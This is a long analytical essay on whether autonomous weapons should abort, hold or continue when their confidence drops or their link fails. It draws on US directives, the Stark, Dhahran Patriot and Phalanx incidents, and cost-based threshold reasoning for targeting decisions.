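Suppose a radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying towards the battery at 300 metres a second, and the battery must hit it at least 5 kilometres out. The missile would reach the battery in about 83 seconds, but it would reach the 5-kilometre limit in 67. An interceptor that averages 600 metres a second needs about 8 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, and launching it takes another 5, so the crew must decide by the 53rd second. If tracking and the first attempt at identification take 15 seconds, 38 seconds remain for a question and its answer.

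The general formula is:

time for a question = (R − r)/v − r/u − d

Here R is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, r is the shortest acceptable distance for the intercept, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and d is the sum of the fixed delays (20 seconds in this example). The performance figures are invented, but they show how quickly the answer changes with the situation.

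| Situation | Seconds left for a question |
|---|---|
| Missile at 300 metres a second, detected at 25 km | 38 |
| The same, with time kept for a second shot if the first misses | 11 |
| Missile at 300 metres a second, detected at 50 km | 122 |
| Missile at 900 metres a second, detected at 25 km | None: the crew is already 6 seconds late |

Doubling the detection distance more than triples the time available to ask a person, because the delays and the interceptor's flight take no longer than before. A force that wants its crews to ask should spend money on detecting missiles from further away. Reserving time for a second shot, including 5 seconds to see whether the first has missed, takes 27 of the 38 seconds, so a commander may have to choose between a better-informed first shot and a chance to correct a miss. Holding fire isn't possible against the faster missile, so the crew needs to be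 told before it appears whether to fire.

Even when there is time to ask, an answer may not come, and the weapon then falls back on its second default, which is either to abort or to fire. If a battery still hasn't identified a track, the weapons control status suggests holding fire under weapons tight and firing under weapons free. Where the directive's clause applies, a weapon that gets no answer must abort, because the clause requires it to obtain one.

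A weapon that holds fire and asks a person needs a second default for when nobody answers, and this default matters more than supporters of holding tend to admit. If 30 of every 100 questions go unanswered, the second default determines what the weapon does in those 30 cases, and supporters still have to choose whether it should abort or continue.

The second default can also determine how long the weapon may wait. The circling munition might have ten minutes of battery left and be one minute from the truck and three minutes from the nearest empty ground. It could then wait nine minutes for an answer if its second default is to attack, but only seven if its second default is to ditch on the empty ground.

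The score may also recover while the munition waits, perhaps because the smoke clears. A designer could let the munition resume the attack by itself once the score is back above 0.8. But a score that wavered between 0.79 and 0.81 would then repeatedly start and stop the dive and send the operator a stream of questions. Engineers often deal with this by using two thresholds. For example, the munition might hold below 0.8 and resume only above 0.9. If 0.8 counts as a constraint under the directive, though, a recovered score probably isn't enough, and the munition needs the operator's answer anyway.

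### Link, operator and platform

A hold needs a working link, an operator who is free to answer, and a weapon that can wait.

The link has to carry the weapon's question to the operator and the answer back, and the question takes much more data. Partial jamming might let a one-word answer through but block the video, so the operator would have to judge the truck from an old picture or a line of text. Transmitting can also reveal the weapon's position to an enemy who is listening. Both problems are more likely when the operator is far away. Scharre notes that the 2023 directive dropped a requirement for supervised defensive weapons to be in the same place as people, who could have shut down a faulty one by hand. Without that requirement, a crew could be in another town and depend on a radio link that a crew beside the launcher wouldn't need.

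An operator is easy to find in today's drone units. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. Armies want autonomy partly to reduce that number. Suppose one operator supervises forty drones, and smoke drifting across a valley lowers the confidence scores of ten of them at once. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the last drone waits 200 seconds. Planning around the operator's average workload would miss this delay, because drones that lose confidence for the same reason send their requests at the same time. The force can keep more operators on call, or put the drones with the least time left at the front of the queue. Any drone that runs out of time before it gets an answer falls back on its second default.

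Some weapons, such as a missile in flight or a munition in the last second of its dive, can't wait for a person to answer. A ground robot that stops in the open under fire may be destroyed while it waits. In these cases, the only options are to abort or continue.

Designers can sometimes avoid that by having the weapon ask early. If the munition alerts its operator when the score first falls below 0.9, it can continue its approach while the operator looks, and it may have an answer before the score reaches 0.8. However, the operator will get more questions, many of them about doubts that would have cleared up without help.

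### When the link fails

CSIS says that most current drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the connection. More capable aircraft have a programmed lost-link behaviour, commonly to loiter, return or land.

A loitering drone circles where it is, or climbs first to regain a line of sight to its operator's antenna. This is a true hold, because the drone can resume the mission if the link comes back, but it drains the battery and leaves the drone exposed. A returning drone flies a planned route to its launch point or another agreed place. It needs to know its own position, so jamming that blocks both the link and the satellite signal can stop it from returning. An armed drone also brings a warhead back towards friendly troops, and an enemy may follow it to its operators. Landing at once requires the least navigation, but it can leave a live weapon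 in a field.

Designers can combine these defaults in sequence, starting with a hold. A drone might circle for two minutes, then fly home, and land early if its battery runs low. For an armed drone, the sequence should specify when the warhead disarms. Flying home is a poor next step for a munition that can't land safely with its warhead on board, so it needs a place to ditch.

The 2012 American directive said that when communications fail or degrade, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive dropped this rule and mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure. The practical difference may be small, because under either version a drone that starts choosing its own targets once its link fails would probably count as an autonomous weapon and need senior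 approval. But designers no longer have a plain instruction to plan for the loss of the link.

Even the 2012 rule only barred a weapon that had lost its link from choosing a new target. It did not require the weapon to hold or abort, so a munition could still finish its dive on a truck that an operator had already selected.

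## The case for continuing

People who favour continuing give different reasons for defence and attack. In defence, they argue that holding fire is also a choice, and one that can kill the people the weapon is there to protect. For example, a track that nobody has identified may be a missile heading for the ship whose gun is holding fire. In attack, they argue that a person has already approved the target, and that the approval still stands if the munition loses its link during its dive or smoke obscures its picture.

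### The duty of self-defence

A commander needs a superior's permission to attack, and the superior can withdraw it, but self-defence doesn't depend on permission. In the standing rules of engagement for American forces, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The obligation supports the case for continuing, because a captain who holds fire because a fast, low track might not be a missile risks the lives of a crew the rules require the captain to protect.

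The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a guide for American military lawyers, lists among the purposes of rules of engagement ensuring that commanders' actions reflect national policy, particularly when they may be unable to reach higher authority. On this view, a firing rule loaded into a ship's computer is another instruction written in advance for such situations.

But the right of self-defence applies only when someone recognises a hostile act or hostile intent, and a track that is 0.55 likely to be a missile isn't clearly either. The right also comes mainly from a state's orders to its own forces. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* notes that, with rare exceptions, individual self-defence is absent from the law of armed conflict. So rules of engagement can let a captain fire without asking permission, but they can't remove the captain's legal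 duties to the passengers of an airliner. The argument from self-defence is therefore most convincing when the approaching object is almost certainly a weapon.

### Guns and missiles on automatic

Defending a warship against a sea-skimming missile is one of the clearest cases for continuing, because there is too little time to usefully consult an operator. Many American warships carry Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun, as their last defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* describes it as firing 20-millimetre rounds at 3,000 a minute at any missile that comes within about a mile. An Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, flies at roughly 600 miles an hour and covers that mile in about six seconds, enough time for the gun to fire 300 rounds.

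In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for tracks, picks out those closing fast on the ship, fires, and stops when the track no longer looks like a threat. It selects targets by their movement and doesn't query IFF (identification friend or foe). Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, works at much longer range and has several settings. In the most automatic one, the crew enters conditions in advance, such as a minimum speed, a maximum height and a heading towards the ship. Aegis then launches missiles at any track that meets them unless someone stops it.

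A captain who selects one of these modes sets the default before any track appears. The weapon fires at an object if its speed and heading fit, no matter how little else anyone knows about it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons allows for this in its exemption from senior review. The exemption covers a weapon that selects its own targets if operators supervise it, it fires only at materiel and not at people, and it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive too fast or in too great a number. The weapon must also be defending a base, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it.

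The terminate-or-ask rule still applies to these weapons, but it rarely stops a Phalanx, because the captain who switched it to automatic intended it to fire on any fast-moving radar contact closing on the ship. Uncertainty requires a weapon to stop less often when its commander has set wider limits.

A second exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical. This exemption is harder to justify by self-defence. A navy that lets a gun on a robot boat keep firing risks killing a fisherman by mistake to save a boat, whereas on a crewed frigate it accepts that risk mainly to protect the crew.

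The exemptions may change in the update that the White House ordered on 5 June 2026. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops, allies and partners at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new rules shortened testing. Testing is especially important when the default is to continue, because a faulty weapon will keep firing.

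### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. The attack killed 37 of the crew. Stark did not fire at the missiles or the aircraft.

The U.S. Navy's investigation, released in redacted form (2018), reconstructs the last minutes. At 21:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it the standard warning. The tactical action officer, running the ship's combat centre, answered "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, but at first nobody in the room noticed. It fired its first missile at about 21:07, roughly when the officer saw the turn. The crew radioed two requests for identification at about 21:08, as the pilot fired the second missile. The first hit at 21:09 and the second less than half a minute later. Phalanx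 was on standby throughout, and its operator had gone to the toilet some 20 minutes earlier.

The rules of engagement allowed the crew to do much more. Ships were to question and warn approaching aircraft in steps, and the rules included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that Phalanx was normally in manual mode because on automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. His worry was sensible, since the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* recounts that the Iraqi air force had flown about 330 similar missions in nine months, and that Iraqi aircraft passed over American warships every day. Keeping the gun off automatic protected those pilots but left the crew with the risk that it might not fire at a real attack.

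It is unclear whether automatic mode would have saved the ship. The Naval Institute's account suggests that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship side-on. But the missiles came in near the limit of the gun's arc of fire and possibly along its blind zone. The Navy's investigators also found that the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and that the crew hadn't test-fired it for eight weeks. Brindel at first said the crew had been switching the gun to automatic when the first missile hit, but the investigators' finding contradicts this.

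The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported the Navy's conclusion that the Stark's combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". Brindel, the ship's captain, conceded deficiencies in the watch but blamed the radars and electronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*.

Stark is also an imperfect example because its crew mostly failed to see that they had a decision to make, rather than weighing a doubtful track and deciding against firing. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach without firing. When a Mirage came within 39 miles, Coontz's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship side-on, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, the metallised strips that ships scatter to confuse radar. The Mirage never turned towards the ship. Someone who favours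 asking a person could reasonably cite Coontz as support.

But questioning the Mirage was useful only before it fired, while it might still turn away. After it fired, Stark had about two and a half minutes, and in the last six seconds only an automatic gun could have responded. A force can question the aircraft and still let the gun fire on the missile if the gun can tell them apart, but Brindel worried that it couldn't.

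### The missile at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base was switched on but didn't engage the missile. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The battery's software ignored uncertain objects by default.

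The radar first swept the sky and picked up an object that moved like a Scud. One detection could be a false alarm, so the computer looked for the object again before treating it as a missile. It used the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where a real Scud would be next, then processed only what appeared in the range gate, a small zone around that point. If an object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud, and the battery could track it and shoot at it.

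The prediction depended on the clock, which counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to hold the result. The conversion therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tick. After 100 hours there had been 3.6 million ticks, and the calculated time was wrong by about a third of a second. At 2,000 metres a second, the speed GAO's figures imply, a missile travels 687 metres in that time.

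| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army's Patriot office told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width or more, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by about two and a half times its width. The system therefore searched empty sky, found nothing to confirm the first detection, and stopped tracking a real missile.

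A restart, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The Army had known of the problem for two weeks, because Israeli crews had recorded a 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their own batteries because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

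Dropping unconfirmed objects is a reasonable default when the second look works, because a real missile will nearly always be where the computer predicts and a false alarm usually won't. At Dhahran the second look would have found nothing whether or not a Scud was there, so the result carried no information, but the software ignored the object because of it. Any rule that stops a weapon whenever confirmation is missing has the same weakness, because a broken sensor can't confirm anything.

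A default of continuing would not necessarily have saved the barracks. An interceptor needs a track to follow, and the computer was searching in the wrong place. Even with a good track, the interceptor might still have failed. Analysts later cut the success rate first claimed for Patriot in that war from 40–50% to 5–10%, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). A better default would probably have been to keep the unconfirmed object on the screen, search a wider area and alert the crew. That is a kind of hold, though it would have had to be brief in the last minute of a Scud's flight.

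### When Phalanx hit the wrong thing

Earlier on the day of the Dhahran attack, Iraqi forces fired two anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Missouri launched chaff. A nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, had its Phalanx gun on automatic, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, though nobody died. The burst did not stop either missile. One fell into the sea, and a British destroyer shot down the other.

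In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising gunnery with the US Navy in the Pacific. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the ship, and Yūgiri's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the accident was partly due to human error, because an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

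Sixty-five people died on Stark and at Dhahran, where the defences did not fire, and nobody died in these two Phalanx errors. That comparison makes the case for continuing look stronger than it is, because four incidents are far too few to give a rate and luck played a large part. The rounds that hit a battleship's armour could have hit people on deck, and aircrews don't always get out. The effect of range probably does generalise, though. A gun that reaches about a mile can rarely hit an airliner, because airliners rarely fly that low and that close to a warship. A Patriot can reach an aircraft many miles away, and in 2003 a Patriot crew following its self-defence rules shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard.

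The case for continuing a defensive operation is good for a short-range gun on a ship whose crew expects missiles. It gets weaker as the weapon's range increases, because more of the things it could hit are harmless and the crew usually has more time to identify them.

### Finishing an attack that someone approved

An artillery shell can spend a minute in the air. The gunners can't see the target or call the shell back during that time, but their commander's approval is still assumed to cover the strike. Supporters of continuing argue that the same should apply to a loitering munition if a person has chosen a truck as its target and a jammer then cuts the radio link, because losing the link doesn't change the truck.

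American policy already accepts weapons that finish an attack without contact with an operator. The directive classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile flies to an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. The department relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, it can detect only targets an operator selected. It seems odd to let a missile that never had a communications link finish its attack but forbid a munition that lost its link from doing the same.

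However, a commander who expects to be able to call off an attack may approve a riskier one. The commander might accept a target such as a launcher parked 80 metres from a busy road because someone will be watching the video and can call off the strike if a bus stops nearby. If the link fails, that safeguard is lost, and the commander might not have approved the attack without it. With the shell, the commander knew from the start that nobody could reconsider after firing. Whether the approval still holds therefore depends on what the commander assumed when giving it. The sensible remedy is to ask the commander in advance whether the attack should go ahead if contact is lost.

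The usual way to continue is terminal guidance, in which the weapon steers itself through the last part of its flight. The operator marks the target on the video, and the software stores a small patch of the image around the mark. It then finds the best match in each new frame, allowing for the target looking larger as the weapon approaches, and steers to keep the target in the centre. Terminal guidance needs a camera and a processor but no radio or satellite signal. It is especially useful close to the ground, where hills can block the operator's link to the weapon and the defenders' jammers may be strongest.

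A tracker of this kind estimates only whether this is still the object that the operator marked, while the munition's score of 0.93 in the running example was an estimate that the object was a launcher. If a person identified the launcher, the weapon only has to keep tracking it, and a falling launcher score may matter little as long as the tracking is steady. If the software identified it, the approval rests mostly on that score, so a fall from 0.93 to 0.55 removes much of the reason for the attack. The tracker can also fail, for example by switching to a neighbouring truck when smoke hides both.

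### Spiderweb and the V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets manually on their screens, but that each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with its own vision software, and detonate on impact.

The strikes are well established, because Ukraine claimed them and Russia's defence ministry acknowledged attacks on its airfields. The account of the software is less firm because it is second-hand. It does not include how many drones lost their links or finished alone, or explain what "rank" means for a drone whose operator had already chosen the target. Spiderweb is reasonable evidence that a force would build its weapons to continue, but it shows little about how well they do it.

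The Russian V2U is a harder case. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, that Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and that it can "reportedly" find, select and attack targets without an operator. The description comes from Russia's wartime enemy. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a capable processor, but it can't easily show whether the software or a person chose a given target.

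If the report is right, a person would at most have approved an area and a type of target for the V2U, not the specific vehicle it hits, so it isn't really an example of continuing after approval. The same goes for the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link, according to Just Security's description of a 2021 report to the UN Security Council. Its maker, STM, disputes that it acted autonomously.

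### How much change an approval can cover

Losing the link gives the weapon no new evidence about the target. If it loses part of the picture, the effect on confidence should depend on why. Suppose the commander in the earlier example, relying on the soldier who watched the launcher fire, is 95% sure of the target when smoke covers the camera. Smoke is as likely over a launcher as over a milk tanker, so the commander should still be 95% sure. If the smoke then clears and the camera shows a shape ten times more likely to come from a milk tanker than from a launcher, the odds that the target is a launcher fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and the commander should be only about 66% sure.

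The argument from prior approval supports continuing through the smoke but not after the tanker shape appears, yet a single confidence score can fall to 0.55 in both cases. A weapon set to continue therefore needs to distinguish between its sensors detecting less and detecting something different, and to stop in the second case.

An approval also becomes less reliable as time passes. In the earlier example, the brigade's drones reached the scattered tanks 20 minutes after someone spotted the formation. At 20 kilometres an hour, a tank moves about 33 metres in the six seconds before an impact, but about 6.7 kilometres in 20 minutes. The area it could be in grows with the square of the time, so after 20 minutes that area is about 140 square kilometres, 40,000 times larger than after six seconds. It may also contain tanks from other units, perhaps including friendly ones, and tanks whose crews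 are trying to surrender.

If a drone had one of the tanks in view when the formation broke up, and kept its camera on that tank, the approval should still hold, because the tank is one of those the commander chose, even though it has moved. A drone that arrives later and finds a tank behind a barn can't tell whether the commander chose it. Under the directive, a general class or a particular model of tank is not a specific target group. A drone that attacks the tank behind the barn has in effect selected a new target, which, according to an article in Just Security, would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original approval.

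A supporter of continuing could answer that an enemy tank is a lawful target whichever formation it belongs to. That is usually true, and it makes the mistake much less serious than hitting a milk tanker. The mistake may also fall outside the directive's definition of an unintended engagement. The definition covers force against objects that commanders did not intend to be targets "of U.S. military operations", and a brigade at war presumably intends to fight the enemy's other tanks too. But the commander may have had reasons for choosing that formation, such as a nearby unit that was about to change sides or a friendly patrol due in the next valley. The drone has no information about those reasons, so it can't check whether they still apply.

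The commander could have planned for the scattering by approving attacks on any enemy tank inside a marked square until a set time. The drones could then continue without exceeding the commander's order. But under the directive they would be autonomous weapons used in an attack, which the local-defence exemptions don't cover, so they would need senior approval before development and again before fielding. The commander would also have to be satisfied beforehand about every tank the drones might find there, including friendly tanks.

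## The case for setting the default by the cost of each error

Aborting suits a slow munition over open country, holding suits a battery with half a minute to spare, and continuing suits a ship's gun when a missile is six seconds away. Supporters of varying the default therefore want the commander to choose it before each mission, based on how serious each kind of error would be.

Commanders have set limits of this kind for air strikes. In the war against the Islamic State group, American forces used a non-combatant cut-off value, which capped the number of bystanders a command could expect to kill in a strike. The cap varied by region, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017). Military Times (2016) reported values of 10 or more in parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi, where a permission might cover one city block for a few hours. Strikes with more expected deaths needed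 approval from a more senior commander, a former official explains in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. These caps covered incidental deaths, not mistaken identity, but they show that a command can set its tolerance for civilian harm by place and hour.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the cost of a mistaken engagement and M the cost of a missed one, with both costs on the same scale. If the weapon fires, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so firing costs (1 − p)F on average. If it doesn't fire, it misses a real threat with probability p, so not firing costs pM on average. Firing is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which is the same as:

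p > F/(F + M)

The threshold for firing depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, the weapon should fire when the track is more likely to be hostile than not. If a mistaken engagement is four times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The munition in the running example uses this threshold, so whoever chose it treated hitting the wrong truck as four times as bad as missing a launcher, perhaps without realising it.

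The rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970 when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to classify a doubtful input. *Removable Defects* (2026), which credits Chow, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It argues that a system is badly designed if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change.

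Two examples with invented values for M and F show how far the threshold can move. In a strike on a parked launcher, the force can probably try again tomorrow, so let M be 1 and F be 20. Then p must exceed 20/21, or about 0.95. The munition should abort at 0.55, and with these values it shouldn't have started its dive at 0.93 either. If a warship fails to stop an incoming missile, dozens of its crew might die, as happened on the Stark, so let M be 100, and let F be 50 for a friendly aircraft with a small crew. The threshold is then 50/150, or one third, so the ship should fire at 0.55. If the track might instead be a full airliner, F could be 1,000, and the threshold would rise to 0.91.

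### Waiting as a third option

Chow's rule also allowed the machine to decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two categories. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should choose a category only when that category's probability is above 0.8, and otherwise decline. Doctors have a similar choice between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating at once. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this choice, and testing is best when the probability of disease falls between them.

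Let W be the cost to a weapon of waiting for an answer, in battery, exposure or lost time, and suppose for now that the answer is always right. Waiting is then best when p is between W/M and 1 − W/F. If W is 10, the ship's crew should wait when p is between 0.1 and 0.8. If W rises above FM/(F + M), which is about 33 for the ship, that range disappears and the crew should decide at once.

In practice, an operator's answer can be wrong, and it is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A "yes" from the earlier operator, who is right nine times in ten, raises p from 0.55 to about 0.92. The strike requires 0.95, so the munition would have to abort whatever the operator said, and asking would only drain its battery. A "yes" from an operator who is right 19 times in 20 would raise p to about 0.96, which is just enough.

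On the ship, a "no" from the operator who is right nine times in ten lowers p from 0.55 to 0.12, well below one third, so asking could prevent a wrong shot. Firing at once costs 22.5 on average, while asking and obeying the answer costs 7.75 plus the cost of the delay, so the crew should ask if the delay costs less than about 15. If waiting would use up the last chance to intercept, the average cost of waiting would be 55, and the crew should fire at once.

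Aborting can also have bad consequences. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that hand over doubtful decisions. When the penalty for an error was small relative to the penalty for a handover, the best setting let the robot act on every prediction. When the error penalty was 20 times the handover penalty, the robot handed over most of its uncertain cases. The model assigns a fixed penalty to each handover and leaves out failures of the fallback.

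A weapon's designers must account for the harm an aborted munition can do where it lands. Let p be the probability that the target is valid, F the harm of striking a wrong target, M the harm of missing a valid one, and A the average harm of aborting. The weapon should then strike only if p exceeds (F − A)/(F + M). If F is 20 and M is 1, raising A from 0 to 2 lowers this threshold from 0.95 to 0.86. If A is larger than F, as it might be when an aborted live warhead would land among houses, the munition should finish its dive however low p falls.

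### Rare threats and false alarms

The p in the rule depends on both how rare hostile tracks are and how good the classifier is. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, roughly the ratio that Patriot batteries faced in Iraq in 2003. Suppose also that the classifier catches 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of friendly flights. For each missile, it produces an average of 0.99 correct alarms and 40 false ones. Only about 2.4% of its alarms are right, so a ship that needs p above one third shouldn't fire on an alarm alone.

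| Friendly aircraft wrongly flagged | False alarms per enemy missile | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.05% | 2 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 96% |

The false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.05%, or one friendly flight in 2,000, for one third of alarms to be right. Meeting the strike's threshold of 0.95 would require a rate of about one in 80,000. Catching more missiles hardly helps, since a classifier that caught every missile but flagged 1% of friendly aircraft would still be right in about 2.4% of its alarms.

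A second check is more promising. If another sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, then when both raise an alarm, they are right about 71% of the time. But if one damaged radar feeds both checks, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second alarm adds little evidence.

The ratio of friendly to hostile tracks also changes with the mission. If a ship has good reason to expect an attack and one track in 20 is a missile, 84% of the original classifier's alarms are correct. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, 99% would be correct. A commander who fixes F and M should therefore also state how common hostile tracks are likely to be, although p may still be unreliable.

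### Graded defaults

A commander can also make errors less likely or less harmful by narrowing the mission. Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical drone that recognises armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The commander could lower F by launching it at night, when the buses are probably empty. Keeping the drone at least 500 feet from schools would reduce the number of buses it meets, and fitting a smaller munition would protect people near a real target.

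These steps can make the drone's alarms much more reliable without improving its software. Suppose the area contains 20 armoured vehicles and 50 buses. The drone would flag about 20 of the armoured vehicles and 5 of the buses, so about 80% of its alarms would be right. If the exclusion zones around schools left only two buses within reach, the figure would be 99%.

Trumbull's commander sets these limits before launch. With a graded default, the weapon would tighten them by itself when its confidence fell. It might keep attacking tanks but stop attacking trucks, or shrink its search area so that its navigation error couldn't carry it over a village. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn to vary the evidence required by type of target. Corn would require something like reasonable suspicion for enemy military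 equipment, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting.

The software could also weigh what else the object might be. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study how to estimate the expected loss in each case, for instance by multiplying the probability of each possible category by the loss it would bring. In one of the two earlier dives at 0.55, the remaining 0.45 of the probability was on other enemy vehicles, and in the other it was on a milk tanker. If hitting the wrong enemy vehicle is a loss of 0.5, the expected loss in the first dive is about 0.23 for continuing and 0.55 for aborting, so the munition should continue. If hitting the tanker is a loss of 20, the expected loss of continuing the second dive is 9, so the munition should abort.

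A non-lethal action has a much lower F, so the weapon can take it on weaker evidence. A munition can follow a doubtful truck and report its position, and a ship can launch chaff at a doubtful track. If failing to launch chaff against a real missile is 100 times as bad as launching it by mistake, the ship should launch it when p is above about 0.01. F still isn't zero, because chaff can draw friendly fire, as it did on USS Missouri.

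The default can also change with the phase of flight. For a loitering munition, a commander might choose these settings:

| Phase | Default when confidence falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the target area | Abort at a place marked before launch | It has no target yet, so little is lost |
| Circling | Hold and ask | It can wait while the battery lasts |
| Early in the dive | Climb back to the orbit and hold | It still has enough height and speed |
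| Last second | Disarm the warhead and stay on course | A turn could take it somewhere nobody has checked |

### The minimal risk condition

Automated cars also need a plan for when they can't continue. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the goal of that plan a minimal risk condition: a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car with a failed sensor might pull onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane if there is no shoulder. The most automated cars must be able to reach this state without a driver's help.

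A ground robot with its gun on safe is in a similar condition, as long as nobody is shooting at it or relying on it for cover. But many weapons have no safe state. A missile in flight can't stop, and a battery that stops firing can still be hit by an incoming missile. Abandoning a car journey also rarely kills anyone, so M is close to zero and a carmaker can nearly always make stopping the default, which a ship's captain can't do.

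Even a car's fallback can cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A weapon's abort routine needs as much testing as its attack routine, because it also moves a heavy object through a space where there may be people.

### Who sets the costs

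F and M are judgements about lives, and informed people disagree about them. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave academic experts and military officers two wartime scenarios and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. Neither group reached reasonable agreement among its own members. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries and 234 American and Israeli officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. If one officer thinks a mistaken engagement is twice as bad as a missed one, and another thinks it is 20 times as bad, their thresholds are 0.67 and 0.95. If the weapon's confidence fell between those values, it would fire under the first officer's threshold but not the second's.

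Doctors deal with a similar disagreement by asking a concrete question. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* gives the example of the most patients a doctor would biopsy to find one cancer. A commander could say how many launchers the force should let escape to avoid one strike on a civilian truck. An answer of 20 gives the threshold of 0.95.

Because such answers are subjective, the medical method then plots the results for a range of reasonable ones. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which uses the same threshold rule to allocate donor kidneys, tests seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, recommends publishing language models' scores across a range of error costs, because no single threshold suits every field. People who disagree about the ratio can still reach the same decision in a particular case.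 At p = 0.55, the munition should abort if a mistaken engagement is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a missed one, so the two officers who chose 2 and 20 would both abort.

A more contested proposal is to let software set some of the weights. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) have commanders design and approve the measures of harm before a simulation and choose among a few plans after it. In between, software weights each measure by how much information its variation provides. They reason that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the plans. This may help sort simulated plans, but it would be a bad way to set F, because a harm is just as serious when it is common.

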